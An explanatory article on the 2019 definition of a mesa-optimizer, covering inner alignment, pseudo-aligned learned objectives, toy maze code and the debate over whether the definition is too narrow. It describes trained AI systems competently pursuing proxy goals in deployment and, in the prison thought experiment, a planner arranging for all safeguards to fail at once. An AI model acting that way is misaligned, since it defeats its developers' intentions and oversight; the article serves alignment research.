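# Defining a mesa-optimizer by internal search over an explicitly represented objective

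## Background: trained models, objectives and search

A mesa-optimizer is a trained machine-learning model that is itself an optimizer, meaning that as it runs, it searches through options for those that score well on some objective. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which defines an optimizer by its internal workings rather than its behaviour. The paper addresses a problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Developers train a model to do well on an objective they choose, but the trained model may pursue a different one.

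### Neural networks and training

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of layers of simple units, loosely analogous to neurons. Each connection between units has a number, its weight, which sets how strongly one unit influences the next. The weights are the network's parameters, and together they determine its output for any input. The network learns its weights from examples instead of having them written by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the features a deep learning model comes to detect, such as edges in a picture or whole faces, emerge from this training process. Even the people who build these models understand their inner workings poorly.

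Training requires a measure of performance, such as a loss, which is a number that measures how badly a model has done on some examples. Gradient descent, the usual method of reducing the loss, calculates how it would change if each parameter moved slightly, then shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single parameter $w$, and the correct answer for the input 2 is 6. If $w$ starts at 1, the model answers 2, and the loss, measured as squared error, is 16. The slope of the loss at that point is −16, so $w$ should go up. A step of 0.05 times the slope takes $w$ to 1.8, the answer to 3.6 and the loss to 5.76. Further steps bring $w$ closer to 3. Training a real network repeats this procedure over billions of parameters and a vast number of examples.

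Reinforcement learning applies to systems that act over many steps. An agent observes its environment, takes an action, and receives a new observation and a reward, a number that measures how good the result was. The rule by which the agent picks its actions is its policy; in modern systems the policy is usually a neural network. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, defines the value of a policy $\pi$ as the total reward it can be expected to collect from a starting state $s_0$:

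$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the ways events might unfold. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to raise this number. Developers of large language models use both methods. They first train the model on an enormous amount of text, then use reinforcement learning to reward desirable outputs and penalize undesirable ones.

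The overview describes maximizing this sum as the agent's goal, as is standard. Hubinger thinks this description is misleading. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals*, he called it the "does-the-right-thing abstraction". Because training selected parameters that did well on the loss, people assume the model is trying to minimize the loss, when they only know that it did well on the cases in training.

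That gap in knowledge matters under distributional shift, when the situations a model meets differ from those it trained on. Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022) illustrates this with an imaginary robot that learns to pick strawberries and put them in a metal bucket. If it trained only in sunshine, it may have learned to recognize the bucket by its gleam, and might then throw strawberries at a streetlight in the evening. Training it in every kind of light would fix that fault but not others, because nobody can list in advance all the ways the world might vary.

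Many mathematical guarantees about how well models perform on new data assume that those data come from the same distribution as the training data. Hubinger argued on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP (2021) that in practice this assumption basically never holds, if only because the date advances. Continuing to train a model while it is in use does not remove the difficulty, because the model has to respond to each new case before anyone can correct its response. Its developers therefore still depend on how it generalizes to that case. Further training can correct the model's later behavior, but some of the actions it has already taken may have irreversible consequences.

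### Search and heuristics

Suppose a programmer writes a route planner to get a robot out of a maze. The planner has a map. It lists possible paths, predicts where each one leads, and scores the result, giving 100 points for reaching the exit and subtracting one for every step. Say it considers three paths. The first hits a dead end after 9 steps and scores −9. The second reaches the exit in 30 steps and scores 70, and the third reaches it in 22 steps and scores 78. The planner returns the 22-step path. This is search in its simplest form. The program considers candidates from a space of options and chooses one based on their scores.

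The programmer could instead have the robot follow the wall. At every junction it turns right if it can, goes straight if it can't, and turns left if neither is possible. In a dead end it turns around. This is a heuristic, a rule that maps a situation to an action without comparing alternatives. It needs no map and hardly any computation. In a maze whose walls all connect to the outer boundary, a robot that starts at the entrance and follows this rule will always reach an exit on that boundary. But if it starts beside a block of wall that is separate from the rest, it can circle the block forever.

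The two programs may take the same path through a given maze, but they differ in how easily they can be given a new task. If the programmer now wants the robot to go to a fountain in the dead end, only the scoring has to change in the planner. With 100 points for the fountain, the 9-step path to it scores 91, the other two paths score −30 and −22, and the same procedure picks the dead end. The wall-following rule has no score to edit, because the exit appears nowhere in it. The programmer would have to work out a new rule or hope that the old one happens to take the robot past the fountain.

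Search is not always better than following simple rules. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, so a program that already has them gains nothing by looking ahead. Many practical systems combine search with heuristics. The strongest chess and Go programs of 2019 searched a tree of possible moves and used learned heuristics to decide which branches to explore.

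Reinforcement learning researchers call what the route planner does decision-time planning. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarizes the term as meaning that an agent consults a world model, which predicts the effects of actions, to determine which actions will have good consequences from its current state. Background planning instead uses a world model during training to improve the policy, which can then act without looking ahead.

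### Training as a search over parameters

Training a model is also a search. The options are the possible settings of the network's parameters, and the score is the loss or the reward. There are far too many settings to compare one by one, as the route planner does with paths, so gradient descent starts from one setting, finds small changes that would improve the score, and makes them. This local search can miss an excellent setting if the settings around it perform badly. Hubinger and colleagues still count it as search, and they call the learning algorithm the base optimizer. The base objective is the criterion it uses to select among models, such as a loss or an expected total reward.

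The model a base optimizer produces does not have to search. Training searches for weights that give an image classifier low error, but when the trained classifier labels a photograph as a dog, it does not, in general, try out labels and score them against a goal. It applies what it has learned, much as the wall-following robot applies its rule.

Training searches for a model, and nothing in the idea of a neural network rules out that the resulting model also searches. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Hubinger gives the example of a network that learns to solve mazes. Training might produce a set of heuristics for when to go left or right, or an algorithm that searches through possible paths across the whole maze and picks the best. Either could earn a high score on the training mazes. Some networks already performed search in 2019, but their designers had built it in. One was TreeQN,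 a reinforcement-learning agent which Hubinger and colleagues cite. It estimates the value of its actions partly by running a tree search over its own learned representation of future states. Hubinger and colleagues asked whether gradient descent could produce something similar without anyone building it in, simply because searching helps with the task.

If a trained model itself performs search, there are two optimizers, each with its own criterion. The base optimizer searches over parameters during training and evaluates them by the base objective. The trained model searches over actions or plans whenever it runs and evaluates them by what the paper calls its mesa-objective. The model acquires this criterion because using it led to good performance in training, not because a programmer specified it. Once training stops, the base objective has no further influence on what the model does.

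The paper gives the example of an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. The base objective gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Another objective might give 1 for reaching something red, and the two cannot be told apart during training because they agree in every maze the agent meets. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent might go to a blue door, or it might navigate just as skilfully to a red object. It might also fail to find its way at all, which is a more ordinary failure and one the paper treats as less worrying than competent pursuit of the wrong objective.

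The definition of an optimizer determines which trained models the paper's warnings about misaligned learned goals apply to. A definition that is too narrow excludes some systems that competently pursue the wrong goal, while one that is too loose includes systems for which the arguments supporting the warnings may not hold.

### From "optimization daemons" to "mesa-optimizers"

Concern about mesa-optimizers predates the term. *Mesa-Optimization*, by Rice, Bensinger and Bloom, traces a similar idea to a message Wei Dai posted to the SL4 mailing list in December 2003. For a while, the usual name was "optimization daemons", from an article Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for the explanatory website Arbital, probably in 2016. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, wrote two posts about daemons in February 2017. Hubinger came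 across the topic at MIRI's summer fellows program, and the 2019 paper grew out of work with other participants there.

Arbital's *Optimization daemons* describes how heavy optimization pressure on a system can "crystallize" it into a new optimizer. Its main example is natural selection producing humans. In its AI example, an artificial general intelligence heavily optimizes one of its internal systems, and an "erupting daemon" suddenly takes over and maximizes something that used to correlate with the amount of available memory. Yudkowsky's remedies included keeping the pressure too weak to create daemons and restricting the solution space so that it could not contain one.

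Hubinger and colleagues kept the underlying concern but wanted to replace the framework, which they thought potentially misleading. They wrote that the term had come out of discussions about humans and evolution and carried anthropomorphic connotations. They based their new term on "meta-optimizer", their word for a system whose task is to produce or tune another optimizer, for instance by adjusting the settings of gradient descent. A meta-optimizer sits one level above the base optimizer, and they needed a word for an optimizer one level below the base optimizer. They took "mesa" from an article by Joe Cheal that proposed it as the opposite of "meta". The article appeared in a journal of neuro-linguistic programming, a school of communication and self-help training. Hubinger and colleagues translate the two Greek words as "above" and "below", but this is doubtful. Merriam-Webster's *That's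 So Meta* translates *meta* as "among, with, after", and *mesa* is closer to "within".

Another older name, "inner optimizer", misled readers into picturing several small optimizers emerging as subsystems inside a network. In the 2019 usage, a mesa-optimizer is the whole trained network, considered as a single algorithm that the base optimizer found.

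## What the 2019 definition requires

Training adapts every machine-learning model to some task, but the model itself may not aim at anything. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system's purpose, what another process optimized it to do, from its goal, what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. *Utility ≠ Reward*, an informal essay adapted from a 2019 talk on the same work, starts from the same contrast between "optimised" and "optimising".

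The paper defines an optimizer to specify which systems have a goal in this sense. A system is an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" for candidates that do well on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The candidates can be possible outputs, policies, plans, strategies "or similar".

### The definition clause by clause

"Internally" means that the system itself does the searching as it runs. A search that produced the system does not count, so a bottle cap, whose designer did the searching, is not an optimizer. The system does not have to search before every action, though. On AXRP, Filan asked whether a person who jumps at a loud noise, or carries out yesterday's plan, is a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger replied that comparing all the options before moving each muscle would take far too much computation. A person might mostly act on heuristics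 and occasionally revise them by careful planning, which would still involve search. He counts humans as mesa-optimizers produced by evolution, though not as a central example.

The search space is the set of candidates. It can be very large, and the system need not examine most of it. Local search counts too, although it holds only one candidate at a time. The system does not have to find the best candidate, because the definition requires only a search for high-scoring elements and sets no standard for how good the search must be.

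An objective function scores each candidate, and it can use any criterion. The criterion need not concern the outside world or the distant future, or resemble anything the developers had in mind. Hubinger said in the interview that he cares about the criterion because a system that selects from a large space puts a lot of selection into satisfying it. People therefore want it to be one they like.

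The last clause requires that the objective be "explicitly represented" in the system. Filan tested this with a deliberately bad maze program. It has a variable called `my_utility`, which holds a function that favours long paths, and another called `my_maximizer`, which returns the option with the lowest score. Given paths of 22, 30 and 41 steps, the program returns the one with 22. Someone who read only the variable names would conclude that it was looking for long paths and doing it badly. Hubinger answered that the program's objective is the negative of the function in `my_utility`, so it is looking for short paths and doing it well. The objective is the criterion that the search applies, which may differ from what labels inside the system suggest.

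The glossary uses "internally-represented" instead of "explicitly represented", which may not mean the same thing. "Internally" specifies only where the objective is, while "explicitly" suggests that an identifiable part of the system computes the score. A network whose preferences were spread across millions of weights might therefore meet the first condition but not the second. The paper does not specify which meaning applies, and critics later raised this issue.

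### The algorithm decides, not the behaviour

Hubinger and colleagues write that whether a system is an optimizer depends on "what algorithm it is physically implementing", not on which outputs it gives for which inputs. Suppose one program plays tic-tac-toe by looking ahead to the end of every possible game, and a second looks up its moves in a list of the first program's move for every position. The two programs play identically, but only the first is an optimizer, because the second doesn't compare moves when it runs.

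The second program resembles a tabular model, which learns the correct output for each input independently. According to the paper, a tabular model will never be a mesa-optimizer. Planning algorithms qualify as optimizers because they search through possible plans, and learning algorithms such as gradient descent also qualify.

Image classifiers generally do not qualify. The paper is right to say only "in general", since a classifier could in principle run some search on the way to its answer. Most classifiers also end by computing a score for each label and reporting the highest, and the paper does not explain why this falls short of search. Skilled performance does not show that a system qualifies. OpenAI Five, a set of agents that played the video game Dota 2 at roughly professional level, looked as if it was trying to win, but Hubinger guessed on AXRP that the agents had many heuristics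 and not much search.

### TreeQN and Universal Planning Networks

The paper gives two concrete examples of neural networks that are optimizers. Their designers built in the search, and the systems illustrate the definition's clauses with learned parts.

The first is TreeQN, which Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017), in *TreeQN and ATreeC*, designed for tasks with a fixed list of possible actions, such as Atari games. The network turns what it observes into a list of numbers, $z$. A learned transition function then predicts, for each action, what $z$ would become and what reward would follow. The network applies this function again to each predicted state, and so on, until it has a tree of all possible action sequences up to a set depth. With four actions and a depth of two, there are 16 sequences. Finally it works backwards from the ends of the tree to score each action available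 now. In its simplest form the rule is

$$Q(z,a) = r(z,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(z',a')$$

where $r$ is the predicted reward for action $a$, $z'$ is the predicted next state, and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. At the last level a learned estimate of the state's value takes the place of the maximum. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9. Going left brings no immediate reward, but the best continuation is worth 9, so left scores $0 + 0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$. Going right brings 2 at once, but the best continuation is worth only 4.5, so right scores 6.05. The agent goes left. (The actual system replaces the maximum with a weighted average, so that training can adjust every branch of the tree and not only the winning one.)

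In TreeQN, the search space consists of action sequences, and the objective is the predicted reward plus the estimated value. But Farquhar and colleagues caution that training ties the transition function only weakly to the real environment, so TreeQN can also be seen as an ordinary network with an unusual, repetitive structure. They tried an extra training signal that pushed the predicted states towards the states that actually followed, but it did not improve performance. The nodes of the tree may therefore not represent real futures. An architecture shaped like a planner is good evidence of search, but what the trained network computes also depends on what its parts have learned.

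*Universal Planning Networks* (Srinivas, Jabri and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that searches by a different method. The network receives an image of a simulated robot's current situation and an image of the goal, and encodes both as lists of numbers. It starts with a random sequence of actions, predicts where they would lead, measures how far that is from the goal, and uses gradient descent to adjust the actions to reduce that distance. After a fixed number of adjustments, it outputs the plan.

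In a one-dimensional example, the robot is at 0, the goal is at 5, and the initial plan is two moves of 0.5 each. The predicted end point is 1, and the squared distance to the goal is 16. The slope with respect to each move is −8, so a descent step of 0.1 times the slope lengthens each move to 1.3. The predicted end point is now 2.6 and the squared distance is 5.76. The same procedure trains networks, but here it changes the robot's plan instead of the weights.

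Training has a separate loss. The inner and outer criteria are, in slightly simplified notation,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{plan}} = \lVert \hat{x}_{\text{end}} - x_{\text{goal}} \rVert^2 \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{imitate}} = \lVert \hat{a} - a^{*} \rVert^2$$

The network uses the first to choose a plan $\hat{a}$, by comparing the predicted end state $\hat{x}_{\text{end}}$ with the encoded goal $x_{\text{goal}}$. The learning algorithm uses the second to choose the network's weights, by comparing the plan with the actions $a^{*}$ that an expert took. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor so that minimizing the planning loss gives the expert's actions, not to make the planning loss itself small. So the designers chose a distance as the form of the inner objective, but training determined what the distance measures. Srinivas and colleagues also found that planning improved when they allowed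 the network more adjustments to the plan at test time than usual, as one would expect if the network is searching for a better plan.

Hubinger and colleagues thought training might also produce such a planner on its own. They cited two 2016 papers in which recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, learned their own optimization algorithms.

### Mesa-optimizers and mesa-objectives

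The prefix in "mesa-optimizer" refers only to how the optimizer was produced. A planner written by a programmer is an optimizer, and a network is a mesa-optimizer if gradient descent finds weights that carry out the same computation. The network's mesa-objective is the criterion by which it scores plans.

The mesa-optimizer is the whole network, including the parts that recognize objects and predict consequences, because the search needs them. The mesa-objective is only the criterion the search uses to score options. Neither is a subagent, meaning a smaller agent that has formed inside the network. The base optimizer can be gradient descent, which follows slopes and might arrive at a network that searches. It does not have to be an intelligent agent that decides to create a helper.

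Filan asked whether someone who decides to play Go and then starts planning moves becomes a mesa-mesa-optimizer. Hubinger thought not, because the person is probably using the same machinery for both decisions and so is one optimizer with different objectives at different times. To produce a mesa-mesa-optimizer, the person would have to search internally through possible optimizers, select one and run it.

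### Three programs for the red-door maze

The paper's example of a maze in which every door is red shows how the definition classifies programs that behave alike. For a small version, suppose the maze is a T. The agent starts at the foot, one step below the junction, and each arm is two squares long. The red door is at the end of the left arm in training maze A and the right arm in training maze B. The agent can go forward, left or right, which moves it one square and turns it to face that way. If a wall is in the way, it stays put. It can reach either door in exactly three moves.

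The first program is a table of moves:

```python
MOVES = {"maze A": ["forward", "left",  "forward"],
         "maze B": ["forward", "right", "forward"]}

def table(maze, step):
    return MOVES[maze.name][step]
```

The second is a rule that heads for red. It checks the colour of whatever is visible straight down the passage on each side:

```python
def rule(view):
    if view.left == "red":
        return "left"
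    if view.right == "red":
        return "right"
    return "forward"
```

The third is a planner that scores end points by redness:

```python
def redness(square):
    return 1 if square.colour == "red" else 0      # the objective

def planner(maze):
    return max(all_plans(3), key=lambda plan: redness(end_point(maze, plan)))   # the search
```

All three make the same moves in mazes A and B and reach the door both times, so the base objective gives them the same score. Only the planner is an optimizer. Its last line is the search, which goes through all 27 sequences of three moves, predicts where each would end, scores that end point, and returns the sequence with the highest score. The objective is the line inside `redness`. The function `end_point` is a separate part, the planner's model of the maze, and supplies the end points that the search scores.

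The table fails the definition because it doesn't compare alternatives. The rule also fails, even though the word "red" appears in its code as plainly as in the planner's. The rule uses red as a cue for which way to turn. It never ranks candidates by how red their results would be, so the red in its code is not an objective.

Two new mazes distinguish the programs. Maze C has a blue door at the end of the left arm and a red ball at the end of the right. In maze D the door is red again, but in an alcove off the left arm, out of sight from the junction.

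| Program | Mazes A and B | Maze C | Maze D | Optimizer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | Reaches the door | Stops with an error | Stops with an error | No |
| Rule | Reaches the door | Reaches the red ball | Stuck at the junction | No |
| Planner | Reaches the door | Reaches the red ball | Reaches the door | Yes |

The planner solves maze D because one of its 27 three-move sequences of forward, left and right ends on a red square. The rule fails because there is no red on either side, so it keeps moving forward into the wall. But solving the maze does not make the planner an optimizer. A programmer could add entries to the rule's table until it matched the planner in every maze of this size, and it would still be looking up moves rather than searching for them.

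### Inner alignment and pseudo-alignment

Now suppose that gradient descent produced the planner, so that redness is a mesa-objective, while the base objective rewards reaching a door. In maze A, both objectives give 1 to the plan that ends at the red door and 0 to the other 26. The same goes for maze B. In maze C, the objectives differ on two plans. The base objective gives 1 to the plan that ends at the blue door and 0 to the plan that ends at the red ball, and redness gives the reverse.

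Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer like this one pseudo-aligned. Its objective agrees with the base objective on past training data, but not robustly on possible future data. If `redness` instead tested whether a square contained a door, the planner would be robustly aligned and go to the blue door in maze C. Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective.

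The paper sums up why training can leave this gap open in two lines, on the simplifying assumption that the mesa-optimizer finds the best policy for its objective:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right), \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right)$$

The base optimizer chooses the parameters $\theta$ whose policy $\pi_\theta$ does best on the base objective, and the model with those parameters chooses its policy using the mesa-objective. In the first expression, $O_{\text{mesa}}$ matters only through the policy it produces. If two mesa-objectives produce the same moves in training, as redness and doors do in mazes A and B, both score the same on the base objective.

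Redness is a proxy, something that correlated with the base objective in training. Another of the paper's examples is a cleaning robot whose objective is the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans floors well until it comes across a potted plant and vacuums up the soil. Pseudo-alignment can also arise without a proxy. The network may be unable to represent the base objective exactly and use an approximation instead, or a mistake may hide the difference between its objective and the base objective. In the paper's example of such a mistake, a robot's objective is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence, and it wrongly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed. It cleans the room because of this error, and would stop if it learned that the dirt still exists.

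Inner alignment is also separate from whether the base objective was a good choice. Suppose the programmers wanted the agent to leave the building, and some doors lead to cupboards. A planner that scored doors exactly as the base objective does would have no inner alignment problem, but it might still choose a door that leads to a cupboard. The paper uses the term "outer alignment problem" for the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intended.

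In maze C, the rule that heads for red and the planner both reach the same ball, so neither is useful to someone who wanted the door. But the rule has no mesa-objective to compare with the base objective, so its mistake is not an inner alignment failure in the 2019 sense.

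## The objection that the definition is too narrow

The rule of heading for red in the maze example reliably pursues the wrong thing, but the 2019 definition does not cover it. In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, a December 2019 post on the forum LessWrong, Matthew Barnett argued that such gaps made the definition a poor guide to the danger. He thought it excluded humans, whom Hubinger and colleagues treat as their model case. It also excluded simple networks that competently pursue the wrong goal.

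### Humans and evolution

Hubinger and colleagues explain mesa-optimization by analogy with evolution. Natural selection is the base optimizer, and its objective is genetic fitness. Most organisms it has produced, such as plants, only carry out heuristics that helped their ancestors reproduce. Humans also plan, so they can do things that evolution never selected for directly, such as building computers. Few people plan in order to spread their genes. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the online version of the paper's second part, suggests that mesa-optimization helped humans survive on the savanna.

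Barnett objected that most human optimization is implicit. People walk around, look for food, talk to each other and do their jobs without consulting an objective function. A commenter replied that the 9/11 attackers must have searched through possible plans for ones that served an explicit goal. Barnett accepted that some deliberate planning would qualify, such as listing every option in a spreadsheet, entering the costs and picking the cheapest. But he thought typical human action was different. He wrote that the brain usually considers at most three or four alternatives when it makes a decision, so it relies mostly on heuristics. He also doubted that the brain compares even those few against an explicit objective.

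Comparing only a few alternatives can still count as search, since the definition sets no minimum. A person who compares three flats by rent and takes the cheapest has searched. Barnett's argument therefore depends on the word "explicitly". He took it to mean that someone could easily extract the objective from the system, and he predicted that extracting a coherent reward function from a human brain would be very difficult. He may be right about the brain, but the paper's definition does not mention ease of extraction.

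Vladimir Mikulik, who co-wrote the paper, later asked Hubinger whether he used "mesa-optimizer" in the paper's sense or more loosely, for anything that optimizes in the way a human does. Hubinger kept to the paper's sense in his answer, which appears in *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*. As on AXRP, he treated humans as "fairly non-central" examples, though here he was not sure that they qualified at all. He would probably exclude a "bag of heuristics", unless the heuristics guided a planning process. This removes the contradiction Barnett saw but somewhat weakens the analogy with humans. If they are a marginal case, their history is weaker evidence about the systems that fit the definition best.

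Mikulik called humans "fairly weird" for another reason, which is that evolution selected them for an objective nobody is likely to choose for an AI. He thought that how closely AI systems resembled humans in representing their objectives would depend on how AI progressed. If developers succeeded by designing elaborate architectures, with separate parts for search and evaluation, the objectives would be more explicit. If they succeeded through larger models and more computing power, AI systems would probably represent objectives much as humans do. He guessed that the second approach would give better results with enough computing power, though he thought the first would be safer. Large language models, which stack many copies of the same basic layer, are closer to the second. By Mikulik's reasoning, we should expect the difficulty Barnett raised about human brains to arise in these models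 too.

Read strictly, the requirement for an explicitly represented objective also rules out natural selection, even though the paper's analogy treats it as the base optimizer. Variants arise, and those that reproduce persist, which looks like search, but nothing in nature stores a fitness function and applies it to candidates. Organisms just leave more or fewer descendants. Gradient descent meets the requirement because programmers write down the loss.

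### Chests and Keys

Barnett's other objection concerned a game he had designed earlier in 2019, after Hubinger suggested building a mesa-optimizer to study. An agent moves around a maze containing keys and chests. It picks up any key it walks over, but earns no reward for doing so. If it walks over a chest while holding a key, the chest opens, the key disappears and the agent receives a reward.

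During training, keys are scarce and chests are plentiful. Suppose a training maze has 3 keys and 10 chests. No agent can open more than 3 chests, and an agent that seeks only keys will usually open about 3, because it keeps running into chests on the way to the next key. Suppose a test maze has 10 keys and 2 chests. The agent needs only 2 keys to earn the highest possible reward, which is 2. An agent that seeks only keys will keep collecting the other 8 and may never visit the chests.

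Barnett proposed to make the test maze much larger than the training mazes, so that only an agent that was still competent could collect many keys there. He also wanted to compare the agent with two hand-written ones, one that collected keys as well as possible and one that opened chests as well as possible. When researchers later ran a version of the experiment, agents trained with few keys collected too many once keys became common.

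In his December post, Barnett asked what a simple feedforward network would be doing if it behaved like this. (A feedforward network passes its input through its layers once and has no memory of earlier steps.) He thought it could use a heuristic of going towards a key if one is in sight and otherwise following the wall. An observer might conclude that the agent was searching for ways to get more keys, but the network would contain no plans to compare. The only selection would come at the end, where the network computes a number for each possible move and the agent makes the move with the highest number.

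Whether that last step counts as optimization may depend on what the numbers represent, and Mikulik pointed out that this differs between agents. In a deep Q-network, or DQN, they are predictions of total future reward. If the network outputs 2.1 for left and 1.4 for right, it predicts more reward from going left, so choosing the higher number is a rudimentary form of optimization. Other methods train a policy directly, and the resulting network might output 0.7 for left and 0.3 for right, but these are only its probabilities of making each move. Training has adjusted them so that the agent scores well, and they need not represent how good either move is. Mikulik thought it plausible to call the DQN agent an optimizer and not the other, though he said he was "quite confused" about the case. A key-chasing network might therefore be harder to classify than Barnett's description suggests, even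 for someone who could inspect it.

Mikulik, a co-author of the paper, commented on the game when Barnett first proposed it. He liked it, but he doubted that collecting keys would be enough to show mesa-optimization if the agent's policy was very simple. He said it would still be a good demonstration of an "inner alignment failure". Under the paper's strict terminology, an agent that only followed a simple rule could not show such a failure, so Mikulik was using the term more broadly than the definition allows.

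Barnett wanted to drop the reference to optimizers and describe the problem as "malign generalization", in which a system does something so bad in deployment that people would rather it had failed completely. A commenter asked for a realistic example that did not involve mesa-optimization. Barnett admitted that he had not argued this point adequately, but replied that if humans are dangerous and are not mesa-optimizers, then something can be dangerous without being one. He gave himself about a 50% chance of writing a post with detailed examples, and the next month he wrote one about a lunar lander that switches between learned rules.

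The argument is valid, but the other commenters disputed its second premise. The argument also depends on which human activities are dangerous. If the worst things people do come from the small part of their lives they spend planning, humans are poor evidence that systems that don't plan are a serious threat.

### Three prisoners

A commenter on Barnett's post made this point with a thought experiment about designing a prison. Alice is obsessed with escaping. She eats, sleeps and talks to people only as far as this helps her get out, and she spends every free moment planning. Carol reads, works and socializes. She would walk through an open door if she found one, but she does not plan an escape. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour trying to escape. For about 30 minutes, a little at a time, he watches the guards and explores the grounds, and for 30 minutes before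 bed he thinks hard about how to break out.

In most respects Bob resembles Carol, since their lives match for 96% of the day. But suppose the prison has five layers of security, each of which is 90% reliable. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all of them fail at once is

$$0.1^5 = 0.00001$$

so the prison holds Carol with 99.999% certainty. This calculation does not apply to Bob, who can arrange for all five layers to fail together, for example by waiting for a night when the same guard is responsible for several of them. Alice will find a good plan sooner than he does, but a prison that cannot hold her probably cannot hold him either. The commenter concluded that the important question is whether explicit optimization for a misaligned goal explains any significant part of a system's behaviour. It need not explain all of it.

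This is a good answer to the claim that humans are harmless examples of mesa-optimization because they rarely plan. It also gives a reason to single out systems that search, since a planner can look for the combination of circumstances in which every safeguard fails. But Carol's risk is low because the prison doors are locked and an accidental escape would require five failures. In a building with no locks, she would get out as easily as Bob, and a system that cannot plan might likewise do great harm where there were no safeguards.

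Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who had talked with Barnett just before Barnett wrote the post, replied that the argument for risk does not depend on the definition. The argument is that a system's capabilities might carry over to new situations while its objective does not. Shah defined the objective here using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting something's behavior by treating it as having beliefs and goals. He thought the definition still mattered for finding solutions, because if every dangerous system had an explicit objective, researchers could try to locate it in the weights and check that it was right. Shah did not expect this to work on a system like Bob.

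Shah read the definition more strictly than Hubinger, for whom Bob's occasional planning would be enough to make him a mesa-optimizer. But Shah's practical worry still applies under Hubinger's reading. Finding the objective that Bob uses in his half hour of planning might explain much about his escape attempts but very little about the rest of his behavior.

### Goals without optimizers

Mikulik was sympathetic to Barnett's objection. He separated two claims that the term "mesa-optimizer" had combined. The first, which he called "Optimisers", is that agents are well described as optimizers. The second, "Mesa≠Base", is that an agent's own goals generally differ from the reward it trained on, whatever the right account of those goals is. He was happy to give up the first claim but wanted to keep the second. Humans fit the second claim because evolution selected them for reproducing and they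 want other things, even if nobody can find an objective function in the brain.

Barnett preferred to go further and avoid, for now, theories about what happens inside these systems. He argued that when people do not understand a phenomenon, they should describe what they observe, because a wrong model will lead them to wrong conclusions. They might, for example, spend years building tools to extract an objective from a network that has none. Mikulik thought this approach discarded too much, because "malign generalization" covers any sufficiently harmful failure, whether or not the system has goals. Mesa≠Base refers to a particular source of harm, in which a system competently pursues something that differs from the reward. It only assumes that a system's goal can be distinguished from the criterion by which training selected the system, and Mikulik found it hard to imagine a theory of goals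 that would rule out this distinction.

Barnett suggested redefining an optimizer as anything people can usefully interpret as pursuing goals, whether or not it searches. The difference between mesa-objective and base objective would then follow immediately. Mikulik agreed that this was easy to do, but he wanted a term that didn't depend on a view of what goals are. He also doubted that goals were only a matter of interpretation, because neuroscientists can study the brain processes behind motivation and people experience their own motives directly.

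In another discussion of the paper, Mikulik gave a reason to care about internal structure. He wrote that describing a system as an agent with an objective always leaves something out, and that the description will fail in some situations. If the system makes its decisions by evaluating X internally, researchers can at least look for failures where that evaluation is badly connected to the rest of the system. For example, an agent in Chests and Keys that counts the keys each plan would bring might behave strangely in a maze where its model of the walls is wrong, or where it mistakes a coin for a key. If researchers know only that the agent has behaved like a key collector so far, they have much less idea when it will stop doing so. This is a strong argument for finding out how a network works, but it doesn't show that only networks with this structure can be dangerous, and Mikulik did not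 claim that it did.

Shah, replying to Mikulik, set out three levels of generality at which people might worry about trained systems:

- At the most general level, a system might generalize badly in any arbitrary way.
- At the middle level, it generalizes badly in a way that makes it sensible to call it goal-directed, and its goal differs from the base objective.
- At the most specific level, it contains an explicit search algorithm, an explicit world model and an explicit utility function, which assigns a score to outcomes.

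The key-chasing network belongs at the middle level because people can predict what it will do by assuming it wants keys. A planner that scores its plans by the number of keys they collect belongs at the most specific level, and so also at the other two.

Shah thought most readers of the 2019 paper began to worry about the most specific level, but he wanted them to worry about the middle one and test their proposed solutions against it. Ideally a solution would also work at the most general level, but he expected most to fail there and did not think this necessarily disqualified them. He was less bothered by people worrying too broadly than too narrowly. This makes sense for designing safeguards, because a method that works for every goal-directed system will also work for those that search, whereas a method that depends on finding a utility function may do nothing about the key-chasing network.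 Shah also thought it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would be optimizers in the paper's sense.

Mikulik largely agreed. He admitted that he usually used the term "mesa-optimiser" for the middle level, though this was "strictly" a misuse because the definition requires search.

### Selection and control

Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, had already described how a system might pursue a goal without searching. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), a response to the mesa-optimization paper, he argued that people use "optimization" for two different things, selection and control. Selection generates candidates, gets feedback on each and eventually outputs one. Simulated annealing, for example, repeatedly changes a candidate, such as a set of network weights, and gradually finds better ones. Bad candidates along the way do no harm because only the final output matters. Control steers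 a single course of events. A heat-seeking missile uses sensor readings to adjust its path, but it cannot fly many paths and keep the best. Each adjustment affects where the missile ends up and what it can do next.

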